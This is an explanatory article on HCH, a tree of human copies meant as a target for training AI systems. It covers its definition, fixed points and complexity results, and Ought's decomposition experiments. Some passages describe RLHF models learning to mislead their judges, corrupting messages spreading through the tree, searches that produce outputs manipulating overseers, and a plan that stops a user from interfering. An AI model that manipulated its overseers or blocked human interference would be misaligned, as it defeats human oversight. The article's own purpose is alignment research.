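# HCH (Humans Consulting HCH): training a system to imitate a tree of human reasoning, and telling when it exceeds the tree

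## What HCH is and what problem it answers

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined process for answering questions. A person works on a question with help from copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described it in January 2016 as a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude after far more thought than one person can give. Nobody can run HCH in full, but some proposals for training AI systems use it as a target, meaning the system should learn to give the answers HCH would have given.

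### Training on human judgment

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Training changes those numbers a little at a time, over many examples, to lower the loss, a score that measures how far the outputs are from what the trainers wanted.

In imitation, the trainers collect answers from someone worth copying and use a loss that is high when the model assigns those answers a low probability. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. This loss is about 0.7 when the model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of one half, and about 4.6 when the probability is one in a hundred. Lowering the loss therefore means making the demonstrated answer more likely, whether or not it is true.

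When a good answer is hard to write but easy to recognise, trainers can ask people to rate the model's answers and then adjust the model towards those that earn high ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods need a person who can tell good answers from bad, and for some tasks there is no such person. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call these tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. They also discuss choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model could copy people's opinions of the designs, but those opinions may be far from the best available. It could learn to predict how transit systems turn out, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. If trainers instead reward something they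 can measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, the system may learn to manipulate users into saying they are satisfied.

Experiments suggest that the rating method goes wrong in roughly this way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and by 18.3% on a programming test. More time might have helped the judges, but missing knowledge is harder to make up for. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed lay readers replies to medical questions, some from doctors on a telemedicine site and some from a language model. Four physicians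 had sorted the model's replies into high and low accuracy. Readers identified the source no better than chance, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. They rated the low-accuracy replies about as highly as the doctors' replies. The study didn't train a model, but training one on these ratings would have done little to reward accuracy.

The obvious remedy is to give the judges AI help, and the results so far are mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in other models' work. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

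### Christiano's definition

Christiano's response was to train the model to imitate a process that consists only of human thinking but can do better than any one person. In a 2018 talk, Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on the idea, explained the appeal of keeping to human thinking. If people endorsed every step of the reasoning, any bad outcome has to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. Ought called this far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than training a system on its results alone and hoping that its reasoning is sound.

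*Implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier essay by Christiano on Arbital, contains most of the construction. Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question with the help of reasoning, programming, experiments, conversation, and an oracle that immediately returns Christiano's considered judgment on any other question. That judgment is whatever Christiano would have written down after spending the same few days on the other question, with the same oracle available. The oracle is appealing because hard questions usually depend on other questions, which it could settle first. For example, how long a flight takes depends on the weather and the crew, and the crew's competence depends on each member's.

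The 2016 post, which Christiano later republished on the forum LessWrong, describes a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym, meaning that its expansion contains the acronym itself. Christiano credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, with suggesting that he use one. Christiano thought HCH was the best way then available to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but admitted that it had plenty of problems. Another version of the post, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, calls it "a pretty problematic model".

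In symbols, write H(Q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult a machine M. Then HCH is a machine M for which

$$M(Q) = H(Q, M) \quad \text{for every question } Q.$$

Mathematicians call such an M a fixed point. If Hugh answers questions with M's help, he gives the same answers M gives on its own. Christiano's essay describes this as a reflective equilibrium, a state in which further reflection doesn't change a person's views.

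HCH is a tree with one Hugh at the top and the copies he consults branching out below. Evan Hubinger, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), calls it "a massive tree of humans consulting each other". Each node is one person answering one question in a limited time, and time spent waiting for the copies below doesn't count. HCH has to stay imaginary because the tree grows too quickly. If every person asks ten questions, a tree with ten levels contains about 1.1 billion nodes.

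### A tree with two levels

Suppose someone asks whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* uses this example because the asker can't easily check the advice. The results take years to show, and the experts know more than the asker. Ought split the decision into three easier questions to help judge experts' answers. Hugh, who has to produce an answer, can use the same three questions. The replies below are made up for illustration.

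| Who | Sees | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | "What factors should someone consider when choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses?" | "Appearance, cost and the risk of complications." |
| Second copy | "How do laser eye surgery and glasses compare on appearance, cost and the risk of complications?" | "Surgery pays for itself within ten years. Glasses carry no surgical risk. Appearance is a matter of taste." |
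| Third copy | The comparison above, and: "Which should a person choose who minds risk more than cost?" | "Glasses. The saving does not make up for the risk." |
| Hugh, at the top | The original question, a note on what the asker cares about, and the three replies as they come in | "Keep the glasses, unless the cost begins to matter more to you than the risk." |

Hugh asks the questions in order because the second and third each depend on the reply to the one before. Each copy sees only what he sends it, so the second doesn't know who is asking or why, and the third doesn't know where the comparison came from. Splitting a question into smaller ones whose answers combine to answer it is called decomposition, and the tree works only in this way.

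The copies know no more than Hugh does, but each can spend a whole session on one part of the problem and read about it. If Hugh is ignorant about eye surgery, the first copy is too, so it should ask a third level of the tree. Ought suggests asking that level which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts and which come up in the most recent clinical trial. Anyone can answer these questions by reading the posts and the trial.

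If Hugh forgets to ask whether the surgery suits this patient's eyes, the advice may be bad even though the copies do their jobs well. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* says that a blunder by the person at the top spoils the whole answer, and that a mistake lower down can do the same if the people who receive it are careless.

### How the recursion ends

The definition sounds circular, and readers of the 2016 post immediately asked where the consulting stops. It stops wherever someone answers without asking for help. The three copies in the table all do this, so that tree ends at its second level.

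Christiano's essay uses chess as an example of a longer chain. Hugh wants to know whether White can force a win from some position. For each move White could make, he asks a copy whether White wins from the resulting position. The copies do the same for the moves that follow, and a copy who receives a checkmate reports the winner without asking anything. Correct answers then pass back up to Hugh, who could never have settled the question by studying the board himself. However, chess positions can repeat, so a copy might ask about a position that leads back to itself. The chain then never ends unless the players' moves are counted and the game is cut off at some limit.

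In general, each question should be smaller than the one it came from, on a scale with a smallest size. Hugh answers the smallest questions alone, so their answers are fixed. Each larger question depends only on smaller ones, so its answer is fixed too. Exactly one machine therefore satisfies the definition.

Now suppose Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer. Then H(Q, M) is M(Q), and the defining equation reduces to M(Q) = M(Q). Every machine satisfies this equation, including one that gives the same answer to every question. Because no one in the tree does any reasoning, the definition doesn't determine what the answer should be.

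Chains that loop have a milder version of the same problem. Christiano points out that a fixed point always exists if the machine is allowed to answer at random, but there can be several, and some are bad. In the extreme case, an answer is worded so that anyone who reads it repeats it. A machine that gave this answer to every question would satisfy the definition. Christiano thought this unlikely, partly because Hugh can answer some questions without consulting anybody. If careful checking turned out not to catch such answers, he recommended sticking to questions that do get smaller.

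Any version that real people carry out needs a stricter limit to ensure that it ends. In Ought's taxonomy, each person has fifteen minutes and a budget of calls to other people. They decide how many calls each subquestion may use, and any unused calls come back with the answer. HCH is the limiting case with an unlimited budget. With a finite budget, the lazy strategy of passing the question on does at least finish, because the calls eventually run out. The last person then answers alone in fifteen minutes, which the first person could have done.

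### Three readings of HCH

People who write about HCH often seem to disagree when they are discussing different things. To sort out these discussions, the researcher Adam Shimi distinguishes three readings of HCH.

HCH can be an ideal of judgment, a clean replacement for the vague notion of what somebody would think after enough reflection. The test is then whether it fits people's existing intuitions, for instance that an enlightened judgment takes in many perspectives and changes only when new information arrives. HCH can also be a step in an alignment scheme, a plan for getting an AI system to do what people want. In this role it is more specific than an ideal, because it describes a structure that engineers could try to approximate, but it leaves open how to build the system. The concerns are practical, such as how close an approximation can get and what resources it needs. Finally, HCH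 can be a model of computation, like a Turing machine. The theorist replaces Hugh with something of known abilities, such as any algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one whose running time does not grow too fast as the problem grows), and works out which problems a tree of those could solve. Even a correct theorem of this kind may reveal very little about a tree of actual people, who get tired and misread their instructions.

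For anyone who wants to use HCH to train an AI system, three practical questions follow.

According to Hubinger's overview, whether the tree is a good target depends heavily on which people are in it and what they do. It also depends on whether the task can still be done well when split up. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subquestions covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. Which tasks can usefully be split is still an open question.

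The full HCH tree is too large to supply examples for training a model to imitate it, so trainers have to build up to it from small pieces. Christiano noted in 2016 that a system made this way cannot be more capable than the learning method it is built on, and he did not know whether it would be as capable.

No one can check whether the training worked by comparing the model's answers with the tree's, because there is no finished tree. Christiano and colleagues also point out that training discards the decomposition, and the model may reach its answers in an entirely different way from the tree.

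## Choosing the people, their time, their messages and their instructions

The definition of HCH leaves many choices open, including who Hugh is. A reader of Christiano's 2016 post observed that HCH is a family of processes, with one member for each choice of person and thinking time. A full specification would also set how many questions each person may ask, how many levels the tree has, what a message may contain and what the instructions forbid. Settings that make the tree more capable often make it harder to trust, so the argument over whether HCH is safe is largely about these choices.

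### The person

Every copy of Hugh shares his values and blind spots, so a billion copies can all make a mistake that someone on a committee of different people might catch. In a real project, "Hugh" would therefore probably be a team with software, house rules and access to outside experts. A team should catch more errors, but its members may want different things, and HCH would then no longer describe any one person's considered judgment.

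Christiano limited his hopes to people who are "suitably prudent and wise". He noted that a more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could have a system that is both capable and likely to reflect their interests.

Talent also matters. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things. But he understood the practical version of the plan to start with agents less capable than an average person, and he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90, living for one day each, would ever discover fire or invent the wheel.

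Even a good and able Hugh may behave unexpectedly with this much help. Suppose he discovers that replying "42" will avert a catastrophe and that any other reply will cause it. If someone then asks for the capital of France, Hugh will reply "42", and so will HCH, because it does what Hugh would do. The example is contrived, but milder cases are easy to imagine. With a billion assistants, Hugh may decide that the user has asked the wrong question and answer a more important one, or mislead the user for the user's own good. Trainers could try to make the system stick to the question, but they would then be asking it to depart from what Hugh would do, when the reason for trusting it was that it does what he would do.

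### The time each person has

William Saunders, a researcher who has compared several versions of the tree, describes people who work for between fifteen minutes and a day. In a day, someone can read up on a subject before deciding how to split it. Longer sessions make it harder to collect the real examples that a trained system needs to learn from. Yudkowsky understood this to be the reason for the one-day limit, since trainers could never collect enough examples if people had to work for a month on each one.

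Short sessions are cheaper to run, but people must rely more on decomposing the problem. A student with a whole term could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook. Saunders asks whether someone could solve it in fifteen minutes by delegating to others, when none of them understand the material and each has only fifteen minutes with the book.

One commenter on the 2016 post complained that even if all this works, it only gives the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but sooner. Christiano agrees that consulting copies does no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expects people who think for long enough to converge on adequate answers. The tree may even have an advantage over an actual long life, because nobody knows what ten thousand years of thinking would do to a person's values, whereas each copy in the tree is at most a day's work away from Hugh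 as he is now.

### How many questions, and how many levels

If each person can ask more questions, they can split the problem more finely, but they give each reply less attention. The table assumes ten levels and an eight-hour working day.

| Questions each person asks | People in the tree | Time to write each question and read the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,023 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 1,111,111,111 | 48 minutes |
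| 100 | about a billion billion | under 5 minutes |

Extra levels make the questions at the bottom smaller and easier. They also add handovers, and a detail can go missing at each one.

A LessWrong user called cousin_it asked Christiano to name the hardest problem he could imagine the middle row solving, with one day per person. The top level has one person, the next has ten, and the tenth has a billion:

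$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^9 = \frac{10^{10}-1}{9} = 1{,}111{,}111{,}111 \text{ person-days}.$$

That is about three million years of one person's work. If everyone sent their ten questions at once, and people on the same level worked in parallel, the whole tree would take about ten days. If everyone had to wait for each reply before writing the next question, it would take all three million years.

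Christiano replied that this was roughly comparable to going "from no calculus to general relativity". He added that it depends on the person and is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic. He also wanted to let messages refer to other nodes (explained later in this section). cousin_it was unsure how optimistic to be, because one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what typical days would look like for people at different levels of the tree. Christiano did not answer that question.

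The amount of labour looks adequate. About 230 years separate the first publications on calculus from general relativity, and three million years of work is equivalent to about 13,000 people working for that whole period. It is much less clear that work done in one-day pieces adds up the same way. Nine out of ten people in this tree are on the bottom level and consult nobody. The person at the top has one day to choose ten useful questions about a theory that nobody has invented yet and to recognise the theory in the ten replies.

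Another commenter, Vaniver, gave the best sketch of how the middle levels might work. In it, Hugh thinks he could prove a mathematical conjecture if he had three smaller results, so he asks a different copy of himself to prove each one. A copy who can't prove his result directly breaks it up in the same way, and somebody further down finds a proof and sends it up. People who get nowhere can report that too. Vaniver conceded that the tree might prove the same small result thousands of times, because people on separate branches don't know what the others have done.

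This works when Hugh can tell which smaller results would help. Yudkowsky looked for a case where Hugh couldn't. In his example, the copies of Hugh start out knowing only arithmetic, are clever enough to understand algebra by evening, and stop work after a day. He asked how a tree of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the loss changes. Second derivatives have everyday analogies, such as acceleration, but Yudkowsky thought that Hessian-free optimization had no analogy good enough for an engineer to work from, and that someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to find one. Christiano answered that the way to settle this was by experiment, and that he expected to manage things that looked harder to him. Ought and others have since tested decomposition on smaller problems.

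### Questions that go round in circles

A limit on the number of levels also guarantees that the tree gives a definite answer. Without a limit, questions can loop, and HCH may then have several fixed points.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob are witnesses, and each says the other is reliable. Hugh believes what a reliable witness says and the opposite of what an unreliable one says. When Hugh is asked whether Ann is reliable, he asks a copy of himself whether Bob is, and that copy asks another copy whether Ann is. A machine that calls both witnesses reliable satisfies the definition, since Hugh would give the same answers after consulting it. So does a machine that calls both unreliable. At most one of these machines is right, but the definition doesn't distinguish between them.

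If Ann vouches for Bob but Bob calls Ann a liar, no pair of definite answers works, because Ann is reliable only if Bob isn't, and Bob is reliable only if Ann is. The only fixed point is a machine that says "reliable" half the time for each. That satisfies the definition, but its answers are no more informative than a coin toss.

cousin_it worried about more troubling fixed points. HCH might be convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. If Hugh trusts HCH on this, he repeats it, and the belief survives every consultation without anyone having had a reason for it. Christiano replied that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and that he wouldn't count on a training method to find the good one by itself.

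Vaniver suggested that each question carry a record of the questions above it, so that a copy who receives the question about Ann for the second time can see the loop and stop. A limit on the number of levels also stops the chain. But the last copy still has to give an answer. If that copy guesses that Ann is reliable, the guess passes up to the top of the tree, which then gives a single answer that is no better supported than before. An instruction to reply "the two accounts only support each other" would help Hugh more.

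### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, Hugh sends a copy one question and gets one answer, and the copy then disappears. Strong HCH lets him keep the copy's address and return with follow-up questions. Its messages can also contain pointers, short references to things stored elsewhere, such as a long document or another copy. Whoever receives a pointer can open it or pass it on unopened. People who write about HCH have mostly had the strong version in mind, often without saying so.

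In the eye surgery example from the previous section, one copy compared surgery with glasses and another made a recommendation based on the comparison. Under weak HCH, if Hugh finds the comparison puzzling, he has to paste it into a question to a new copy, who hasn't read the clinical trial behind it. Under strong HCH, he can ask the copy who wrote it. He can also send the copy making the recommendation a pointer to that copy, so the two can sort out details Hugh never thought to ask about.

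Christiano worked out a version of this in which even the original question arrives as a tree of short messages linked by pointers. A copy sees a few messages at a time. He can open a pointer, create a new copy, send a message to an existing copy or write a reply. Questioning a copy leaves that copy unchanged and creates a second one who remembers the exchange, so different people can question the same copy without interfering with each other. As in Ought's taxonomy, there is a budget to divide, here perhaps a billion operations.

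Pointers would spare the tree much of Vaniver's repeated work, because a copy could pass around a finished proof. But continuing conversations could weaken the time limit, because a copy who keeps his memory and can always be asked for more is close to a person with unlimited time. One critic also wondered why Hugh would still be needed if the part of the tree below him is already more capable than he is. He could keep going back to the same copy, and it isn't obvious what his own thinking adds.

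### What each version can compute

Hubinger compares the two versions mathematically, replacing Hugh with a polynomial-time algorithm and assuming that M is a perfect fixed point. HCH "accesses" a class of yes-or-no problems if, for every problem in the class, Hugh has some strategy that makes M's answer correct every time.

The proofs use a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time according to a table of rules. In Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, Hugh receives a complete description of the tape, carries out one step and sends the updated description to a copy, who carries out the next. When the machine halts, the last copy reports the result and everyone above repeats it. The description has to fit in a message, so the proof covers only the class PSPACE, the problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the length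 of the question, however long the computation takes.

In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Hubinger improved the result to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. A machine that runs for so long can fill far more tape than a message can describe, so in this proof nobody sees the whole tape. Hugh instead receives a question such as "What state is the machine in after $i$ steps, and what symbol is it reading?" He answers it in four moves:

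1. He asks a copy for the machine's state and the symbol it was reading after $i-1$ steps.
2. He asks two more copies for the symbols just to the left and right of that position.
3. He looks up the rule for that state and symbol, which gives the new state and the direction in which the machine moves.
4. He reports the new state and the symbol now being read.

Copies who have to find a symbol elsewhere on the tape do so in a similar way, tracing it back through earlier steps to step zero, where the answer is known. The method works because large numbers take few digits to write. If a question is 100 symbols long and the machine runs for $2^{100}$ steps, the step number has only 31 digits.

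Strong HCH can solve a much larger class of problems. Pointers can represent a tape of any length, and Hugh only opens the part next to the machine's current position. HCH can therefore follow any program that eventually halts, so it can solve every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some program is guaranteed to answer correctly.

All of these results are lower bounds, and they depend on a tree of unlimited depth. In a tree of ten levels, the strategy for EXP would follow the machine for fewer than ten steps. Complexity classes are also a poor match for human ability, because they describe how the work grows as problems get larger. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type believed to be outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. Hubinger regards the proofs as something like analogies, useful for getting a rough idea of how powerful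 each proposal is.

The proofs are more informative about safety. The people in them don't need to know what problem they are solving. Each one applies a rule to a few symbols, and all the intelligence in the final answer comes from the program. If that program were an AI system with harmful goals, every Hugh could apply his rule correctly without knowing that he was helping to run it.

### Why Hubinger expects the tree to be aligned

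Hubinger's case for the safety of HCH is that it is "just a bunch of humans after all". If those people follow an instruction not to run arbitrary Turing machines, he thinks there is a strong case that the tree is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its users want, though it may still make honest mistakes. He also sees an advantage in everyone knowing what HCH consists of. People can think about what each person in the tree does and how they affect each other, which is much harder for a system trained simply to earn high ratings.

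One reader replied that human society is also made up of humans and regularly does things that no single intelligent person would have chosen. Two more specific objections are that messages could corrupt the people who read them, and that people may be unable to see what they are part of.

### How one bad message spreads

Saunders describes the worry that a message might corrupt whoever reads it, turning them against the task. It could be a misleading philosophical argument, a threat, or an odd string of text that happens to make people misbehave. An attacker could hide it in the original question, or a copy of the human could come across it by accident. The corrupted copy then includes the message in his reply, which corrupts the copy above him, who can put it in questions to all the other copies below.

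Large trees make this much worse. If each of the 1.1 billion people in the ten-level tree independently had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in this way, about 1,100 of them would. The rate would have to be about one in 1.6 billion for an even chance that nobody did. No one knows the real rate, but people have never had to be that reliable.

An adversary with a powerful AI system could search for an innocent-looking question that leads somebody deep in the tree to write the harmful message while answering it. Telling people to avoid strange searches of their own would not help against this.

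Ordinary persuasion may be a bigger danger than any magic string. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes its viewers is fragile, because it probably won't work if it's reproduced with a small error. An idea that appeals to human nature can survive such errors, because when one person passes on a slightly garbled version, the next person's own inclinations restore it. Suppose Hugh is a little too inclined to see threats. A copy of him who reads an anxious report asks anxious questions, and the replies are more anxious still. The final answer is distorted without any attacker, and everybody in the tree finds it convincing.

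The direct defence is to limit what anyone reads. Saunders contrasts high-bandwidth oversight, in which people read whatever they have time for, with low-bandwidth oversight, in which each person sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set. He reports Christiano's speculation that a set of $10^8$ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of $10^{30}$ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, $10^8$ inputs cover every two-word phrase, and $10^{30}$ cover phrases of about seven words. With a small enough set, researchers could hope to check how people respond to every input.

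Christiano explains how people could still handle longer texts. Suppose Hugh breaks down whenever he sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". An attacker can exploit this by including the phrase in a message if Hugh reads messages whole. To prevent this, each copy of Hugh can be shown a single word and answer questions about it. Further copies combine these answers into a description of the sentence's meaning, without anybody reading the phrase. The attacker then has to get someone in the tree to come up with the phrase, which should be harder, especially if people vary their wording at random.

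Persuasive arguments are more difficult because somebody eventually has to decide whether the conclusion follows, and Christiano wasn't sure people could do that without looking at the whole argument. He later added that this scheme can't provide security on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

Small messages also keep people from using much of what they know. Wei Dai, who has questioned Christiano's plan, gives the example of translators, who can't write down everything they know about a language and can use much of that knowledge only when they see a whole sentence. He thinks being helpful is similar, because working out what a user means and what they would object to takes a sense of people that nobody can fully spell out. A tree that works two words at a time would take requests too literally and often miss their ambiguity.

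Christiano accepts that the tree would lose some abilities this way, and proposes recovering them by learning to use outside sources, such as human translators, safely. He also thinks small pieces can achieve more than people expect, and tried a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports this with claims about lines and angles. If they still disagree, the judge looks at a single pixel. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggests that a tree could build up a description of the picture from pixels. But Saunders points out that this is nothing like the way a person sees a cat. With messages this small, researchers have to work out the reasoning explicitly in advance, and the tree no longer benefits much from human common sense.

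Limiting the size of messages may not make the tree safer overall. Someone who sees only a fragment is less likely to be corrupted by an attack, but also less likely to recognise one. Hubinger doubts that low-bandwidth oversight can do much and thinks people need to read large messages. His case for alignment therefore concerns the version with large messages, in which corruption spreads most easily.

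### Good people in a system nobody understands

Yudkowsky's objection applies even if nobody is corrupted. He begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows only English follows rules for shuffling paper, and the room he sits in gives fluent replies in Chinese. In Yudkowsky's view, the room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, which shows that a whole can have a property its parts lack. If the room orders a meal in Chinese, the man has no way to ask for a dish he likes.

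Goodness may fail to carry over in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines kind and moral people operating the parts of a Turing machine, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Even if they are free to break the rules, they can't tell when they should, because they don't know what the machine as a whole is computing. When he pressed Christiano on what a large tree would look like, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, without any of them having a global view. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

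Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thinks a system becomes misaligned only if something in it optimises for the wrong thing, as when a search tries millions of plans and keeps whichever scores best on a flawed measure. He plans to start with agents that don't do this kind of optimisation and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it. He agreed that well-meaning people could still end up running such a search, and that his approach would then be "back to square one".

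Both men accept that good people can produce a bad system, so Hubinger's reassurance about a bunch of humans isn't enough by itself. Their remaining disagreement is about whether hard problems can be solved in pieces that somebody understands. Yudkowsky can't see how people who learn algebra in a day could produce advanced mathematics except by running a program they don't understand. He also expects that if the tree contains a search for outputs its members approve of, it will turn up outputs that manipulate them. If Vaniver's picture of the conjecture is typical of difficult work, Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker, because everyone in that tree knows what they are trying to prove and can read the proofs that come back.

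The objection also counts against small messages. A copy who reads a full question and a page of reasoning can notice that a plan would hurt someone, but a copy who sees only two words is in much the same position as the man in Searle's room.

### What the instructions forbid

If good intentions aren't enough, the instructions matter more. Saunders describes three arrangements. In the first, Bob takes a job on an online work platform, reads ordinary questions and uses his common sense. In the second, Alice and a team of safety researchers write down 100 million possible questions with the correct way to split each one, and this table replaces Bob. In the third, Bob follows a manual that Alice's team has tested on people like him. Saunders found it hard to trust the first arrangement as the tree grows, because Bob might hand control to an unsafe process without realising it. Alice's preparation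 is supposed to prevent that.

Wei Dai pointed out that this gives up part of HCH's original appeal, which was that it seemed to draw on human judgment without requiring researchers to foresee every problem. With a table or a strict manual, researchers have to foresee the problems again. Saunders largely agreed, but thought Bob could still catch some mistakes, such as a typing error in a question that would make the table fail.

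Some of the rules in such a manual would concern how to word a question. Suppose Hugh wants to know what to do for a user. He might ask one copy what the user values and another which action is best according to those values. The second copy is then optimising for an imperfect summary of what the user wants. If the summary is wrong, the best plan for achieving it may include stopping the user from interfering. Christiano suggests asking instead, "Given that my best guess about the user's values is this, what should I do?" The copy then knows that the summary is only a guess and has a reason to check with the user. Christiano also expects a careful copy to notice when a plan includes preventing a human from interfering, and to drop it.

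Other rules would forbid whole methods. Hubinger's example is a ban on running arbitrary Turing machines, and Saunders would add a ban on searching through every possible text for the one that wins the most approval. Some people would have copies decline questions about politics or decision theory, where they think human reasoning is most likely to go wrong. But people badly need help with these subjects, and an adversary may force a decision about them whether or not the copies discuss them.

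Every ban takes away something the tree could have used. Wei Dai objected to Hubinger that it wasn't clear how a tree with small messages could do complex tasks without running arbitrary programs. Hubinger answered that this was an objection to how capable HCH would be, and that he had only been defending its alignment. Wei Dai replied that alignment alone is trivial to achieve in that case, because a tree where everyone is instructed to answer only simple arithmetic questions would be perfectly safe but useless. He argued that claiming HCH is aligned means little unless the claim specifies how capable HCH has to be.

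Hubinger conceded the point and restated his view. He thinks a tree of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be misaligned. He preferred to discuss HCH for a specific person rather than for a specific level of ability, since nobody knows what strange things people might have to do to reach a given level. That is a reasonable way to make the claim precise, but it doesn't answer Wei Dai's question for anyone who needs the tree to solve a hard problem.

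## Finding out how much the tree could solve

Nobody can run the full tree, so researchers have to estimate its abilities from smaller cases. They also need this estimate for training, to recognise when a model exceeds the tree by giving answers or relying on knowledge that the tree would not have reached.

Success in a small experiment is stronger evidence about what a large tree could solve than failure is. If twenty people can solve a problem in short sessions, a tree of a billion can probably solve it too, since some of the billion could do what the twenty did. But the billion might still succeed where the twenty fail.

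### The decomposition hypothesis

HCH can solve hard problems only if people can split them into pieces that one person can finish in a short session without seeing the whole. Ought called this way of working factored cognition. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) explain that the pieces have to be self-contained, meaning solvable by someone who doesn't know what they are for. Someone solving part of a physics problem need not know that physics is involved. Ordinary teamwork is less demanding, because an engineer designing an electric car's battery knows that it is for a car.

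The range of questions people must be able to split into smaller ones depends on the tree's job. If the tree only checks an AI system's proposals, people need to split questions of the form "How good is this proposal?" These can still cover many fields. Judging a proposal for a new drug, for example, involves chemistry, medicine and economics. Developers will also be tempted to use another way of training if it gives much better results without splitting questions, even if they trust it less.

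### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually need a computer program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player spent ten minutes making notes in a shared document and writing code. Then a new player, who had not seen the work before, took over. The relay ended when somebody got the right answer, which the website could check.

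The players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans thought that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, that player could solve 32 problems in 48 hours. This comparison is rough, because each problem got little time and only 25 had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans didn't compare the two methods rigorously, and they thought players might improve with practice.

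Players spent much of their time catching up. One described opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read them. If catching up takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for new work, so an hour of progress takes 30 people. A thirty-minute turn leaves 22 minutes, so three people are enough. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a task that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

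Mistakes were also hard to remove. The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug remained at the end because it was so hard to find in ten minutes.

The relay differed from HCH in ways that make the result hard to interpret. The players were different people working in a line, and each inherited the whole problem with everyone's notes. In HCH, a copy of Hugh would get only the question about prime numbers, with much less to read. Before anyone played, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, predicted that one of the harder problems would take more than 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, though he suspected that the fifth player might solve one by ignoring the first four. John Wentworth, another researcher, later heard from a participant that this was roughly how problems got solved.

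### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next experiments used real trees, in which each person saw only their own node. Ought also switched from splitting up a problem to splitting up the job of checking an expert's answer. If this worked, people who knew little about a subject could check the answers of experts who knew a lot.

In the experiment in Ought (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a case for the claim, using smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw a single step. Some saw the main claim with the smaller claims and had to assume the smaller ones were true. Others saw one of the smaller claims with its quotations. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

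Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true. It also tried showing judges only the claim, or the claim with quotations but no smaller claims.

| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 2 | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 11 | 36% | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 10 of 11 | 42% | 69% |

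Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time, so the arguments helped. But these figures are biased upward, because Ought picked the passing mark for each row after seeing the data. With three other settings for the full argument, accuracy was 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the data weren't enough to tell whether the full argument was better than quotations alone.

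Some false claims got through because the evidence against them was scattered across the review. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which fits the claim. The whole review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation did. Ought suggested letting the second expert explain the problem as well as quote. That would help here, but some reviews praise a film over a whole paragraph in which no single sentence is strong evidence.

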